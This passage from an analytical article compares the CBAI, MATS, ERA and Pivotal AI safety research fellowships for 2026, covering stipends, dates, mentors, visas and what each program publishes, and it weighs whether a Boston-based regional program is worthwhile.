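The table compares the four programs in summer 2026. Most of the MATS terms come from MATS's *Summer 2026* and its call for applications. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) is the main source for Pivotal. ERA's dates come from C2D3's *ERA*, a University of Cambridge notice. The figure for ERA's pay is less certain because it comes from a third-party listing, Opportunities for Youth's *Cambridge ERA:AI Research Fellowship 2026 in the UK* (2026), which lists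 a salary of £34,125 a year, or about £6,560 for ten weeks. CBAI's cohort size also comes from a third party, AI Safety Tracker.

| | CBAI | MATS | ERA | Pivotal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 9 weeks | 12 weeks | 10 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Dates | June 8 – August 10 | June – August | July 6 – September 11 | June 29 – August 28 |
| Fellows | 30 planned | 120 planned | 24 named | About 25 planned |
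| Stipend | $10,000 | $15,000 | About £6,560 | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows |
| Compute | Up to $10,000 | $12,000 | | Offered, no amount given |
| Housing | Provided for fellows from outside Cambridge | Provided | Provided | £2,000 toward it for fellows from outside London |
| Subjects | Technical safety, governance, technical governance, economics | Alignment, interpretability, security, governance | Technical safety, governance, technical governance | AI safety research and policy |
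| Visas | No sponsorship | J-1 visas for Berkeley, no support for London | Support offered | Fellows arrange their own, with help |

MATS paid $1,250 a week, about an eighth more than CBAI. At $1.30 to the pound, ERA's pay would be about $850 a week and Pivotal's between $870 and $1,160, so CBAI was toward the upper end of the group.

CBAI may have to raise its stipend to keep up with other fellowships. MATS now advertises a stipend of $19,200, or about $1,600 a week, and $24,000 of compute for summer 2027. ERA has raised its stipend to £10,000 for the ten-week program that starts in January 2027. ERA's *About the Fellowship* doesn't list accommodation among the benefits, though, so fellows may spend much of the increase on rent. Pivotal is also changing its format, and Tobias H describes its January round as 15 weeks or more.

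All four programs give fellows both an outside mentor and in-house research managers, and fellows at CBAI, MATS and Pivotal meet their mentor about once a week. All four also offer extensions. About three quarters of MATS fellows and about half of CBAI's first cohort continued into one. Pivotal's figure of about 90 percent is apparently the share of extension applications it accepted, so it isn't comparable with the other two.

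### Differences that matter to an applicant

The best reason to choose CBAI is probably access to the Boston universities. CBAI's spring fellows with local mentors spent one day a week in the lab, whereas MATS is independent of the University of California, Berkeley, and does not give its fellows student cards. For someone hoping to do a doctorate at Harvard, MIT or Northeastern, a summer near a possible supervisor could easily be worth more than the extra money from MATS. CBAI has not reported any fellow going on to such a doctorate, but Pivotal says some of its alumni went on to doctorates at Oxford, Stanford and elsewhere.

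MATS has much closer ties to AI companies than CBAI does. One large group of its mentors shares a single application, and Anthropic opens that group's program with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood and other organizations pitch projects. Fellows try out ideas for about a week before submitting their preferences. CBAI fellows can also work with company researchers, as Fang did with Marks, but CBAI has not advertised anything on that scale.

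Because MATS is larger, it can also cover more unusual subjects. It planned to have 100 mentors in summer 2026, including one in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of when people can justifiably trust an AI system. CBAI, with about 30 fellows, might go a year without a mentor in a field that small.

For policy research, ERA is a strong alternative. It lists 17 of its 24 summer 2026 fellows under governance or technical governance, with projects on subjects such as corporate criminal liability and AI in public procurement. CBAI is the only one of the four with a separate economics track, but the mentors may matter more than the track. One ERA fellow wrote labor policy recommendations for the United Kingdom. Another, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni, studies the economic effects of AI at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, but spent the summer on a project at ERA.

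ERA may also suit people who arrive with their own idea. It accepts fellows first, then helps them develop a project and finds them a mentor. Pivotal, like CBAI, usually starts with the mentor. In its 2025 call, *Applications Open*, Pivotal recommended ERA to people who would rather be matched with a mentor.

CBAI is usually not an option for applicants without permission to work in the United States. MATS says about half of its fellows are international, and it arranges J-1 exchange visitor visas for those who go to Berkeley. ERA offers visa support in Britain. According to Pivotal's *Entry & Visa Information* (2024), its fellows could enter Britain as academic visitors, and some nationalities needed no visa. That guidance is two years old and covers stays of up to six months, so a fellow who wanted a long extension would need to check what else was required.

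One person could apply to all four fellowships in 2026, since the deadlines were January 18 for MATS, April 12 for both CBAI and ERA, and May 3 for Pivotal. Häberli and colleagues say Pivotal's main form takes under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor, while ERA's essay questions take about two hours. Pivotal accepts around 3 percent of applicants. CBAI has not published an acceptance rate, so outsiders can't tell whether it is easier to get into.

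### Do the programs share mentors?

CBAI, MATS, ERA and Pivotal recruit from the same places. Recent announcements from all four mention Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, and those from CBAI, MATS and ERA also mention RAND. Other programs have ties to the Boston area too. Pivotal advertised for fellows through Harvard's careers office. Harvard FAS Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow* lists MIT among the places Pivotal's mentors work. Sarah Schwettmann, a MATS mentor and co-founder of the AI research organization Transluce, describes a research post at MIT in the MATS profile *Sarah Schwettmann, Jacob Steinhardt*.

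Two programs that advertise mentors from Google DeepMind may have no mentor in common, because the company employs many researchers. Checking for overlap would require the names of mentors who actually took fellows in the same season, and CBAI has not published such a list.

### What the programs publish about themselves

ERA is the most open about individual fellows. It publishes each fellow's name, a short biography and the project title, so readers can look for the finished work later. CBAI has published nothing similar.

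MATS reports program-wide totals, while CBAI does not. MATS counts more than 215 publications in four years and says that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. These figures don't show how many of those alumni would have entered the field anyway. MATS also ended its summer 2025 program with a poster session that covered every fellow's project.

MATS and Pivotal publish participants' ratings, but CBAI does not seem to have published any. MATS fellows gave one recent program an average of 9.4 out of 10, and Pivotal fellows gave theirs 8.8 for quality. These scores are weak evidence, and Häberli and colleagues themselves warn that satisfaction scores are easy to game and do not measure research impact.

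The retrospective on the 2024 PIBBSS fellowship, which brings people from fields such as biology and the social sciences into AI safety, is an older example of a fuller evaluation. It included mentor ratings. CBAI has not released any so far, though it could collect them with a short form at the end of each summer.

### Is a regional program worth having?

In *Announcing the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, CBAI's founders called the Boston area "particularly important" for building a community of students and researchers interested in AI safety. Chicago, also outside the Bay Area, has a similar program. According to a listing titled *Summer Research Fellowship (2026)*, the University of Chicago's XLab offered a ten-week fellowship in 2026, with a $10,000 stipend and housing, for work on AI safety, nuclear security or both.

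Much of the rest of the case is inference. A professor who runs a lab at MIT is unlikely to move to Berkeley for the summer, but may take on a fellow who can come to the lab. MATS allows some remote participation, so the professor could mentor through MATS, but the fellow would lose daily contact with the lab. A local program can also keep fellows involved after the summer, since those who study nearby can teach in AISST or MAIA in the autumn. Students in those groups can meet researchers without traveling to California.

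There is little evidence that fellows stay in Boston. Goodfire, Redwood and Constellation, the three destinations CBAI names for its first cohort, are all in the San Francisco Bay Area. If that pattern holds, the fellowship is adding more to the Bay Area's AI safety community than to Boston's. This could still be good for AI safety, but it weakens the argument that the fellowship builds a lasting local community.

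A second center might also make the field less dependent on the Bay Area and London. If American visa rules tightened or MATS shrank, new researchers would have another way to enter the field. This protection is only partial because CBAI cannot sponsor visas and relies heavily on one funder.

The main argument against regional programs, also an inference, is that they duplicate overhead. Housing and research managers cost more as a cohort grows, but an application system or a method for evaluating results costs about the same for 30 fellows as for 120. In April 2026, CBAI was advertising for someone to improve its selection and matching, while MATS already had a staged application process and several years of experience with it. Sharing some of these systems could save money without closing the Boston program. It is hard to say how much, because Good Ventures lists $350,000 for CBAI's first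 summer but no equivalent figure has been published for the other programs, so cost per fellow can't be compared.

The programs also compete for applicants. The Pivotal round advertised at Harvard ran from February 9 to April 10, 2026, almost the same dates as CBAI's spring fellowship, and its application deadline was two weeks earlier. Pivotal later offered $1,000 for recommending a successful applicant, ten times the value of CBAI's gift card. Some people go through several programs. Jazon Szabo, a 2026 ERA fellow, had already completed MATS and the LASR fellowship.

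This competition probably does little harm overall. Pivotal has 25 places and a 3 percent acceptance rate, which implies more than 800 applications, and some of the people it rejects are presumably good enough for a place elsewhere. Mentors may also be less scarce than they seem. MATS received applications from 115 prospective mentors for summer 2025 and used 57. Some of the others may have been unsuitable or changed their minds, but more people appear willing to mentor than even the largest program takes on. Competition is likely to be strongest for the best-known mentors and the strongest applicants, who can choose between programs. CBAI's lower stipend and later deadline put it at a disadvantage to MATS in attracting them.
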